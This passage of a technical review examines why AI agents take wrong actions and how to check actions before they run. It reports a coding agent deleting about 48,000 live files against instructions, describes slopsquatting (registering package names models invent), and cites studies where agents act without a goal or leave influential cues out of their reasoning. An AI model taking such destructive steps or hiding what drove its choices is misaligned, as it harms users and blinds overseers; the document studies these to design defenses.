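The September case probably did not involve a misleading name. A developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Windows to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was supposed to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It completed 10 of the 11 repair jobs without trouble. The last required rebuilding a test environment called the "mirror".

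Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one that deleted the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the original files. The new script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files it found there.

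The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were files in the old mirror, and the developer counts the other 48,218 as part of the live project. The script also reached the folder where git keeps the project's history. Afterwards, git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. The developer had not kept an up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

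A script that treats links as ordinary folders would have deleted the same files even if the folder had been named `folder_7`, though the word "mirror" may have suggested a self-contained copy. The agent picked a sensible target, since its task was to rebuild the mirror, but it missed that 614 of the folders inside were links. Windows marks junctions, and a script can check for the mark before it enters a folder.

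The faulty script caused a large loss because of the agent's permissions. The developer had told the agent not to touch the originals, but apparently nothing on the computer enforced this. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov points out that the built-in version does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux programs.

Having several news reports about this case adds little to the evidence because they rely on the same Reddit post by the developer, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* drew on the post, and InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* drew on TechRadar. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files the developer lost.

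### Packages that a model invents

Names have a more direct effect when programmers install software. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can download from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install` followed by a name installs the Python package registered under it. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and then the command normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name for free, and the same command will then install whatever that person has uploaded.

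An attacker can exploit this by asking popular models many programming questions, collecting the invented names that come up often, and registering them. *PackMonitor* (2026), which proposes a way to stop models from writing such names, describes this method. The method resembles how Qi and colleagues measured which tool name a model predicts. The attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

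*Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it is missing from the registry or was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff. The second condition is needed because an attacker can register a name the model invented, which makes the package real even though the model had no grounds for recommending it.

The same paper separates induced inventions from natural ones. In an induced case, the user asks for code that uses a nonexistent package, and the model complies. This is close to a name-driven choice, since the misleading name is in the input. In a natural case, the model produces the name itself, much as Huang's small planner wrote Blocksworld actions that were not in its problem. Natural inventions fall outside the strict definition because the input has no misleading name for a renaming test to replace, even if a similar association between words produces them.

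#### How often it happens

The best-known measurement of invented packages is by Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2025). They gave 16 open and closed models about 40,000 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a language model, and checked more than a million packages that the models recommended. Of these, 19.7% did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names.

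Those models are now old. In May 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reported rates of 3.6% to 5.0% for that year's leading models. The two results don't show how much any one developer's models improved, because the earlier average also included much weaker models.

Small models still invent many more names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the packages in their Python answers. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the roughly 100,000 packages it named. Adding retrieved information to the prompt reduced the average rate for Python to 11.5%, so the models invented packages partly because they lacked the relevant facts.

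The 24.7% figure does not count modules from Python's standard library as missing packages, since they come with the language and need no entry in the registry. Counting them as missing would have raised the figure to 32.3%.

An invented package name that many users will receive is more useful to an attacker than a high rate of invented names. In *The Range Shrinks*, the model with the lowest rate mentioned invented packages 1,098 times in 39,969 prompts, or about once every 36 prompts. These mentions covered 605 different names, so each name came up less than twice on average, though a few may have come up much more often.

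*WildCode Revisited* (2025) likewise suggests that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes. When five of them answered prompts from real chatbot conversations, they used 403 different Python modules, of which 47 did not exist, and they seldom invented the same name. This makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. *The Range Shrinks* found that people had already registered some of the invented names, at least one of them with malware. Models also still suggested names that had once hosted malware.

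#### Whether the names come from association

The evidence that models invent packages because the names sound right is indirect. Every model in *The Range Shrinks* invented more names in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points, whereas Spracklen and colleagues had found the reverse. The paper suggests that newer models have learned npm's simpler naming conventions better than Python's. Python package names can be single words or contain underscores, dots or hyphens, and the name used to install a package can differ from the one used in code (`beautifulsoup4` and `bs4`, for example). This variety gives a model more ways to combine familiar parts into a plausible but wrong name.

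The paper offers this only as a possible mechanism. A more direct test would be to change a word in the request that doesn't affect which package is needed, such as the user's company name, and check whether the invented package name changes too.

#### Agents that install packages themselves

These rates describe models that write code in answer to a prompt. There seem to be no published rates for agents that also search a registry, run the install command and read the result. Such an agent may do better because it gets an error message when it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, and can then look for the right name, as it can after calling a tool that isn't on its list.

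This correction stops working once an attacker has registered the name. The install command then succeeds, and the agent may see nothing unusual. The malicious code may be able to read whatever the agent can read, including access tokens like the one at PocketOS. An agent could therefore have a low rate of failed installations and still be exposed, because installing a malicious package doesn't count as a failure.

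*Names Can Hurt* (2026) presents a coding agent that checks for invented packages, designed for models that run on a user's own computer. The agent extracts package names from the code in the model's answer. If one appears to be invented, it prompts the model again at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. The temperature rises from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.2. If the model runs out of retries, another model takes over.

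More randomness can stop a model from repeating a name, but it may also lead it to invent new ones. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, models invented 19.3% of their Python packages when they always chose the most likely next token, compared with 24.7% under their ordinary settings. Retrying therefore works only as well as the check on each new answer. That check has to do more than confirm that a package exists, since the attacker's package exists too. The agent in *Names Can Hurt* uses a classifier that also checks the package's metadata, because a name, like a copied tool listing, cannot show who is behind it.

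## Testing whether an action depends on the task

The PocketOS agent deleted a volume although its task did not call for deleting anything. Researchers can test whether an agent's action depends on its task by changing only the task in the agent's input and checking whether the action changes too.

### Blanking out the goal

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, interrupted agents partway through tasks in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the task description with `xxxx` but kept the history of actions, the current observation and the list of permitted actions. The agent could then act or ask the user a question. Five models answered ten times at each of 400 such points. The table shows how often they acted.

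| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

The models acted more often when the context suggested an obvious next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe can open the safe next, while one that has only picked up the phone must decide where to take it. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was an obvious next step and in 28.9% when it had to make such a choice.

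These rates do not show that the agents ignore a goal when they have one. The earlier actions in the history came from an attempt at the full task, so they are good evidence of the missing goal. Some actions, such as looking around, also make sense under almost any goal.

Buying a product is harder to excuse, since asking the user was an option. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 WebShop responses, 920 of which included an acknowledgment that it lacked the user's requirements. GPT-5.4, as judge, classified all 920 actions as dependent on those missing details. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated a goal. It then inferred that the user probably wanted grey curtains because it had just selected them, and bought them.

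Liu and colleagues also ran whole tasks with damaged descriptions. One ScienceWorld task called for a red box if a temperature was above 150°C and a green box if it was below, but the damaged version said only "the box" in both cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, even though it could ask for the missing information. It failed 62 tasks that it had solved with the full description, and in 59 of those it never asked. This is better evidence of a fault than the `xxxx` test, because here guessing led to failures that a question could have prevented.

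Both tests require only sending text to the model. Software could run the `xxxx` test before each action by asking the model to make the same decision without the goal, and pausing if the answer stayed the same. But this would also interrupt many sensible actions that continue what the agent had been doing.

### Changing the goal

Replacing the goal with a different one is a fairer test because the agent then has a complete task to follow. Liu and colleagues built 458 cases in which the action recorded in the original session was wrong for the new task. For example, if the recorded action selected a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one. They tested seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters before and during fine-tuning to imitate recorded sessions. The table shows how often some of them still chose the recorded action.

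| Model and environment | Before training | After 20 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 0.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 7.4% | 5.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| Ministral-8B, ALFWorld | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |

The models rarely kept the wrong action before training, but they kept it more often with training in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Some of the early rise may have come from the models learning to answer in the right format, since unreadable answers counted as not keeping the action. This is less likely to explain the rise after step 20.

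The probable cause is that imitation training rewards a model for predicting the recorded action, which it can often do from the preceding actions without using the goal. The models' attention to the words of the task also fell during training, but this is weaker evidence because later parts of the text can also carry information about the task.

Qwen3-8B still repeated unsuitable actions after the researchers trained it on sessions in which every response began by restating the task. In one case it correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. The goal-replacement test did not include larger commercial models, which may behave differently.

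#### A penalty for forgetting the goal

To preserve the influence of the goal, Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the training, called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL). Negative log-likelihood measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For each recorded response, the method computes this loss once with the original task and once with a similar but different task, then takes the ratio:

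ρ = loss with the other task / loss with the original task

A model that uses the task should find the response more surprising under the wrong one, which gives a ratio above 1. The penalty applies when the ratio falls below its value at the start of training:

penalty = 0.3 · max(0, log ρ_start − log ρ_now)

Suppose the losses start at 1.5 and 1.0, so the ratio is 1.5. If training lowers them to 0.22 and 0.20, the model predicts the response much better, but almost equally well under either task. The ratio is now 1.1, and the penalty is about 0.09.

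On task types held out of training, the penalty raised average success from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also made Qwen3-8B repeat unsuitable actions less often. The other task had to be similar to the original. In ScienceWorld, using similar tasks raised Qwen3-8B's success from 25.4% to 32.3%, while using randomly chosen ones gave 24.7%. The recorded response is probably already unlikely under an unrelated task, so the model has little to learn from the comparison.

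Only someone who can train the model can use the method. It only preserves the model's initial dependence on the task, because the penalty is zero whenever the ratio is at or above its starting value.

### Ignoring the task and following a word

Even when an agent ignores its task, a name may not be the reason for its action. The goal tests left the history, the observation and the list of actions in place, and any of these could have led to the action.

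An agent can also pass these tests just by matching words in the request to words in the tool names. It calls `archive_files` when asked to archive the invoices and `purge_files` when asked to purge them. Its action changes with the goal, but if someone swaps the two tools' names, it does the wrong thing in both cases.

To tell these faults apart, a tester must change the goal and the names separately. Calculating selectivity, the measure from the car wash studies, likewise required both the couch and the lamp. In the table, "action" again means what the software does, whatever the tool is called.

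| | Action changes with the goal | Action stays the same when the goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Action changes when the names are swapped | The agent matches the request to names | The agent follows one name regardless of the task |
| Action stays the same when the names are swapped | The agent follows the tools' functions | The agent follows a habit, a position or some other cue |

Liu and colleagues did not swap names, so their results show that some actions depended too little on the task, but do not show that a particular word caused those actions.

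### Removing the fact that should decide

A similar test changes a single fact instead of the whole goal. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) defines causal state binding as an action changing when the deciding fact changes and staying the same when only irrelevant details change. In the main tests, the model chose one of six responses, such as option A, option B, veto or defer. Jia set the correct response in advance and kept that label out of the prompt.

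When Jia removed the deciding fact, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. This mainly confirms that the test works, since a model can hardly choose correctly without that fact. More informatively, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max still chose correctly every time after Jia added an irrelevant suggestion. But in that experiment the deciding field contained the code of the correct action, so the models only had to copy it. When the field came from a different case, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3%. A simple program that checked whether the field belonged to the current case reduced both rates to 3.3%.

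Jia also tested whether the binding measure could predict failures in more realistic work. Six models read 300 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems, and had to name the files that needed changing. An answer counted as a success if a correct file was among the first three and the model had broken no hard constraint. Predictions based on the model, the project, the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers and similar information had an AUC of 0.873. Adding the binding measure raised this to 0.935.

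AUC, also called AUROC, measures the share of success–failure pairs that a prediction ranks in the right order. The share ranked in the wrong order fell by about half, from 12.7% to 6.5%. This is a useful improvement, but it concerns finding the right file, not repairing the bug.

Testers can use the measure without access to activations and before an agent changes any files, but they need repeated runs and have to know which facts should matter. A low score also doesn't show which cue the model followed instead.

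### Information that the agent has but does not use

An agent may choose badly because it misunderstands its situation, or because it has the right information and doesn't act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in a small grid world. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It received a complete text map at every step and could move left, right, up or down.

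Probes read the agent's location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from the model's activations. The researchers also estimated how much the agent valued each situation from the moves it chose, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They then compared the expected value of the best move with that of the actual move:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

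To take invented numbers, suppose the probe gives a 75% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 25% chance that it is in another. Moving right is worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, and moving up is worth 1 from either. The expected value of moving right is 1.5 and that of moving up is 1, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.5.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the agent's location was harder to read after reasoning. In situations the probes had not been trained on, they found the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The moves therefore became more consistent with the estimated beliefs, although those beliefs had become less precise. Even in decisions where every probe was correct both before and after reasoning, the gap after reasoning was still 0.288.

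The size of the gap is uncertain because the value estimates were poor. They correctly predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing among four moves would be right about 25% of the time. The researchers also fitted separate value models for the two stages, so some of the apparent improvement may come from a better fit.

Asking the model about its situation avoids this difficulty. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning at many points, recorded which move it preferred, and separately asked it about its surroundings. In 161 cases, its preference changed from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of these, all six of its reports about the current situation were correct. They also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in its chosen direction and walked into it anyway.

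The failures resemble those of the car wash models that identified the problem and still answered "walk". But the grid world had no misleading name, so its failures show only that having a fact is not enough to make an agent act on it. Probes could read an agent's beliefs before it moves, but they require access to activations and would not show which part of the input outweighed the fact.

### When the choice settles

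A warning based on the model's reasoning has to come while the reasoning still contains or affects the choice. Okcu and colleagues define commitment as the earliest point after which the model's preferred move no longer changes. The median commitment point was almost exactly halfway through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preference. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice in the text, its preference had settled before the statement, typically by about 520 tokens. A monitor could not identify the commitment point as it happened, because the preference could always change later.

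Models may make some choices even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before two small open models had written any reasoning, whether each model would call a tool. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test. The tasks may explain part of this success, since the answer is predictable when no tool suits the request.

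The researchers also pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call, which changed up to 79% of decisions in one setting. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B originally declined to use it. After the push, the model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. Its written reasoning seemed to explain the call, but the push had caused it.

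Other decisions form during the reasoning. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), the signal of a needless tool call in Qwen3-4B had an average precision of 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model trained to reason about whether to intervene also formed its decision late, whereas without reasoning the decision was readable from the start. A probe that reads only the end of the prompt, like Qi and colleagues' conflict probe, could miss a decision that forms later.

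The reasoning can also change the choice. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The model switched to that move every time when its confidence in its favourite had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that confidence had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. By contrast, pushing the model's activations towards a particular move worked no better than pushing them in a random direction.

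### Whether the reasoning mentions the cue

Even if the written reasoning affects the choice, it may leave out the cue that mattered. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and examined the 10,276 cases in which the answer switched to the hinted one. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

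Models acknowledged a hint 69.9% of the time when it was an answer key in a metadata tag, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before. A different grading method raised the measured overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Someone who reads only the final answers would miss far more mentions of the hint than someone who reads the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers.

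Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower rate of 20.7% for 11 models tested in December 2025, but this includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. When Mehta told the models to report any hints, they reported all of them in the main experiment, but in a separate control they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. In a further experiment, the same instruction increased how often they followed misleading hints from 29.5% to 53.2% of trials. Asking an agent to report the cues it uses would therefore produce many false alarms and could make the cues more influential.

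*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out another weakness of keyword counts like Mehta's. A model can mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint played no part in producing it.

#### Cues that arrive through tools

Agents receive many names in tool results, and models seem less likely to acknowledge cues that appear there. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. They put the same text in either the user's message or a tool result.

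When its answer matched the preference, every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring the answer if the evidence of the preference came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also disclosed the tailoring less often when it had to infer the preference.

A low disclosure rate matters less if the model seldom follows the cue, so the researchers also calculated the share of all answers that followed it silently:

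silent share = share that follow the cue · (1 − share of those that disclose it)

The share of all answers that followed the cue without disclosing it was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results than for user messages. For example, if half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those disclose it, this share is 20%. However, some answers may have matched the preference by chance, in which case the model had nothing to disclose. If evidence from tools had less influence, these chance matches would make up more of the answers that appear to follow the cue without disclosing it.

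A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tried to detect the tailoring from the context and the final answer. Adding the reasoning raised its AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 when the evidence was in the user's message, but had no clear effect when the evidence was in a tool result. With the reasoning included, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73, which is too low to rely on this detector for approving actions.

#### From planted hints to names

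Turpin and colleagues used the method in 2023, as Young recounts, and showed that models could be swayed by features their explanations didn't mention, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Most word associations are less explicit than either set of hints, so models may mention them less often than these rates suggest.

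*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of a name. The researchers created pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one feature. If the model's decisions flipped only by chance, about as many should flip in each direction. The researchers looked for features that produced a clear imbalance but that the model cited in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

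In the hiring task, names associated with Black applicants raised the rate of interview offers by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points in four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models mostly did not cite the names. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application mentioned a minority religion. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

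This is evidence that particular words affected decisions, which neither the goal tests nor the grid world provides. The method also requires no access to the model's internals. But an effect of three points appears only over many pairs, so it can't show whether a name affected any single decision. A language model proposes the features to test after reading a small sample of the applications, so the method can miss features that the language model doesn't propose.

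Software can also apply a paired test to a single action before it runs. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats an agent's decision with the influence of outside text weakened and flags the tool call if the agent no longer makes it. This roughly doubles token use. The method is designed to catch malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails, but a name that misleads the agent in both runs would pass the check.

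## Checking a proposed action before it runs

A renaming test on each proposed action could catch the misleading names that AttriGuard misses. Other checks ignore the agent's reasons and determine whether the rules permit the action, what the names in it refer to, or what it would change.

### Renaming the tools and asking again

Before a proposed action runs, software could replace the tools' names, ask the model for the action several more times, restore the real names in each answer, and count how many answers match the original action. This procedure combines steps from tests that researchers run offline, and no published system seems to use it on live actions.

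In the invoice example, the user wants last year's invoices off the shared drive but recoverable. Suppose the agent proposes `purge_files`, which deletes them permanently. The software holds the call and repeats the decision five times, each time with new random labels and a new tool order.

| Renaming | Label for `archive_files` | Label for `purge_files` | Agent's answer | Translated back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
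| 1 | `tool_k4` | `tool_r9` | `tool_k4` | `archive_files` |
| 2 | `tool_m2` | `tool_b7` | `tool_m2` | `archive_files` |
| 3 | `tool_d5` | `tool_x1` | `tool_x1` | `purge_files` |
| 4 | `tool_h8` | `tool_c3` | `tool_h8` | `archive_files` |
| 5 | `tool_w6` | `tool_f2` | `tool_w6` | `archive_files` |

agreement = answers that match the proposal / all answers = 1/5 = 20%

With so little agreement, the software would not run the deletion without a further check. Proposed actions should count as matching only if their arguments are also the same, since a call to the right tool can still delete the wrong folder.

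A model's answers vary even when the names stay the same, so the software must also repeat the decision with the original names. Suppose all five of those repeats give `purge_files`. If the names made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five out of five against one out of five would occur only about 5% of the time. If only two of the five repeats give `purge_files`, the agent's choice varies even with the original names, and the name may have little to do with it. The full check therefore takes ten extra decisions and still detects only strong effects.

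The new labels must be consistent. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes two ways of replacing the names in a program. One applies a single mapping everywhere, which leaves the program's structure intact. The other draws a new name at each occurrence, which breaks the links between places that refer to the same thing. An agent would lose such links if the same tool appeared as `tool_k4` in its history and `tool_m2` in its tool list.

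Finding every mention of a tool's name is laborious. For a study of tool search, *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval of Unused* (2026) masked 3,220 mentions in documentation and six in users' queries, and some brand names could still remain unmasked. Any rules that refer to tools by name must also use the new names, so *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework that checks whether agents follow procedures, restates its rules with them.

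#### When disagreement is a false alarm

Low agreement may only mean that renaming the tools removed useful information. Wu and colleagues replaced the names of 15 tools with labels from `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept the descriptions and parameters. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 100% to 80%, while Qwen 3 4B stayed at 100%. Gemma's original choices were all correct, so flagging any change would have been a false alarm.

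The number of false alarms also depends on the rule for stopping an action. If each renaming had an independent 20% chance of changing a correct call, a rule that required all five answers to match would stop 67% of correct calls, and a rule that required at least three matches would stop 6%. But the false alarms may come from the same few badly described tools every time. If renaming always changed correct calls to 3 of the 15 tools and never changed the others, both rules would stop 20%.

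Milder renaming would lose less information. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyse satellite images, replaces only the first word of each tool name with a synonym, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. But a synonym also keeps the association. If the word "clear" makes an agent more likely to choose `purge_files`, it might also make the agent more likely to choose `erase_files`.

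*EO-Gym* evaluates agents by renaming tools, and *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) does so by rewriting problems without changing their solutions. *What is in a name?* (2025) is closer to a live check because it removes the names of people and places from texts just before a program compares their meaning. But it does not compare decisions with and without the names.

Disagreement can have a harmless explanation, so it is a better reason to examine the action more closely than to refuse it. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the action is right, because an agent that misreads the request or follows a misleading description will make the same mistake under every set of labels.

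### Simulating the plan

A plan validator avoids the problem of lost names because it doesn't rely on what names mean. Suppose the invoice agent also has `find_files`, which lists the files from a given year, and `share_archive`, which gives the auditors access to an archive. The goal is met when the invoices are off the drive and the auditors have access to them. The agent proposes `find_files`, `purge_files` and `share_archive`, in that order.

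| Step | What it requires | Does this hold? | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_files` | a year | yes | the program has a list of invoices |
| `purge_files` | a list of files | yes | the invoices no longer exist |
| `share_archive` | an archive ID | no | the validator rejects the plan |

Only `archive_files` produces an archive ID, so the third step is impossible. The validator detects this before anything runs. A program that checked each call only when the agent made it would have allowed `purge_files`, whose own requirement is met, and stopped the agent at the next step, after the invoices had been deleted.

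If the plan had ended after the second step, every step would have been allowed, but the validator would still have rejected the plan for missing the goal. If somebody had written the goal only as "the invoices are off the drive", the same two steps would have passed. The check is only as good as the stated rules and goal. It also passes plans with unnecessary steps, such as the extra web searches that some training methods try to discourage.

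### Showing the model only the next tool

The same rules can remove unsuitable tools before the model chooses one. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes a method called Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF). Each tool has a contract that lists the information the tool requires and the information or result it produces. A search program finds the shortest sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and the model sees only the first tool in that sequence.

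In one task, the user wants to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The program already has the date, the event's description and the new time. Updating an event requires its ID, which only `search_events` can produce, so the model is shown only `search_events`. Once the program has the ID, the model is shown only `update_event`. It is never shown `create_event` or `delete_event`, although both sound relevant to a calendar request.

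The researchers tested six ways of choosing the visible tools on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. They used 100 tools and four models from Amazon and Anthropic, for a total of 2,448 runs. The tools returned prepared results, so no real service could fail.

| Tools the model sees | Tasks completed | Wrong tools per task | Tools per step | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 1.25 | 100 | 24,569 |
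| Five with the most words in common with the task | 61% | 2.36 | 5 | 4,407 |
| Ten with the most words in common with the task | 72% | 1.93 | 10 | 5,039 |
| All whose required information is available | 65% | 1.98 | 5.73 | 4,354 |
| All on the shortest path to the goal | 99% | 0.03 | 1.90 | 2,555 |
| Next on the shortest path (CMTF) | 99% | 0.01 | 1 | 2,405 |

Choosing tools by shared words gave worse results than showing all 100 tools. A needed tool could be left off the list if its wording didn't match, which can also happen with Anthropic's tool search.

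In the fourth row, the models saw only the tools whose required information was available. Surprisingly, they did worse than with the full list, even though the short list always included the right next tool. Perhaps hiding `update_event` until the event's ID was known led them to pick the nearest visible substitute, such as `create_event`, when they should have searched first.

CMTF's 99% is weak evidence of how well the models choose tools, because they were given only one. The program had already picked it, using correct contracts and a correct goal that the researchers supplied. The benefit also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate rose from 48% to 94%, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even when shown all 100 tools, so for Sonnet the filter mainly saved tokens.

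CMTF's contracts can record only what a tool adds to what is known or achieved, so they cannot record that `purge_files` destroys something. If the goal were only to clear the drive, `purge_files` and `archive_files` would be equally short routes to it. The method allows a penalty for risky tools, but the main experiments counted only steps.

Hiding a tool also works only if the software refuses calls to it, since agents sometimes call tools by names they remember. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three ways to constrain a model, from weakest to strongest. A program can state a rule in the prompt, check the model's answer against the rule, or remove the model's ability to break it. Hiding a tool that the software will still run if called gives only the weakest protection.

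#### Where the goal and the contracts come from

Users rarely state a formal goal. "Take care of this email" could mean summarising, answering, archiving or deleting it. *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) adds a stage that infers the goal and asks the user when several goals seem likely. On 120 tasks with seven models, always accepting the most likely goal selected the wrong one in 19.4% of runs. Asking the user when in doubt reduced this to 2.5%.

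Another method picked the goal whose description most resembled the request. It never picked the wrong goal when the request was clear, but it did half the time when the request was ambiguous. A word can therefore cause the filter to pick the wrong goal before the model receives any tools.

The drawback of asking was a needless question on 16.8% of clear requests. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, had little room to improve. It completed 97.5% of tasks with every tool visible and 100% with the new method, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 29.2% to 98.3%.

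In *Contract2Tool*, Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer the contracts from tool names, descriptions, documentation and records of earlier runs. Agents completed 98% of tasks with the best set of inferred contracts, compared with 99% with handwritten ones. That set relied on documentation and on records of the state before and after each call. If a contract is inferred from a name alone, the name's associations could still mislead the agent. For example, if a model assumes from the name `archive_files` that the tool keeps files recoverable, every later check will rely on that assumption, whether or not it is true.

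*ToolGate* (2026) adds a condition that an action's result must meet before the program updates its record of the state. This check could reveal that a contract is wrong, but only after the action has run, which is too late to prevent a deletion.

### Looking up what a name refers to

Many mistakes in the last steps before an action concern a particular file, module or storage volume, which software can look up in the live system. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built such a check for coding agents. It extracts the names in a proposed command and tests whether each one exists in the location the command refers to.

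In one of their examples, an agent tries to import `env` from a module that has `Env` but not `env`. In another, it asks for `textual.src` although the project's folders are arranged as `src/textual`. Both names are plausible but would fail. The researchers first examined 120,801 tool calls from a public collection of agent runs and found 9,595 that referred to something missing or broke a tool's rules. Missing files and wrong paths accounted for 43% of these, and missing Python modules or symbols for 42%. When an agent recovered from such an error, it typically needed three more steps.

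On a separate test set of 2,508 actions, StateMirror caught 72.2% of the faulty ones, and 94.0% of the actions it flagged were faulty. Its median running time was 1.5 milliseconds. When agents received its warnings during live runs, they corrected 97.8% of the flagged calls. Most of the faults it missed involved names it had failed to extract from the command.

This check catches names that refer to nothing. It would miss a misleading name that refers to something real, or an invented package name that an attacker has since registered. Catching those errors requires a lookup that returns more than whether the name exists, such as a tool's verified provider, or a storage volume's permanent identifier and the environments that use it. At PocketOS, such a lookup could have shown that the volume held the live database, whatever label the agent had seen.

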